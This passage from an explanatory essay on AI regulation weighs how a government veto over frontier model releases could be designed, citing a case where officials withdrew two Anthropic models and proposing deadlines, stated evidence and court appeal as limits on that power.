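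A deadline would protect developers from a slow regulator, but lawmakers would have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. If the release may then go ahead, a company could overwhelm an understaffed agency with documents and wait. But the agency can block a model by doing nothing if the release must wait for its decision. A sensible compromise is to extend the hold for a short, fixed period, after which the agency must either give written reasons for blocking the model or allow the release.

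### Could a government misuse a veto?

The Fable 5 case shows how a government might misuse a veto. Officials took two models away from all of Anthropic's customers without publicly explaining the danger, and lifted the order after the company accepted several commitments. Those commitments look harmless, but a government that can withdraw a company's best product could use the same leverage to demand favours unrelated to safety. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters. There is no evidence that politics motivated the order, but this is hard to rule out without stated reasons.

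Outsiders with a veto could also be too lenient. A government that wants its companies to win the AI race might approve nearly everything, and a company could then cite the approval as proof that its model was safe. Keeping companies liable for harm after an approval, as Amodei and Mowshowitz want, would give them a reason to keep doing their own checks.

Denying the government any such power would not remove the danger, because the government has already used export controls to the same effect. A statute could restrain that power by requiring officials to state their evidence, letting the company respond, and allowing a quick appeal to a court. Under such a statute, the Commerce Department would have had to say in June what was wrong with Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic could have shown a judge that other public models found the same flaws.
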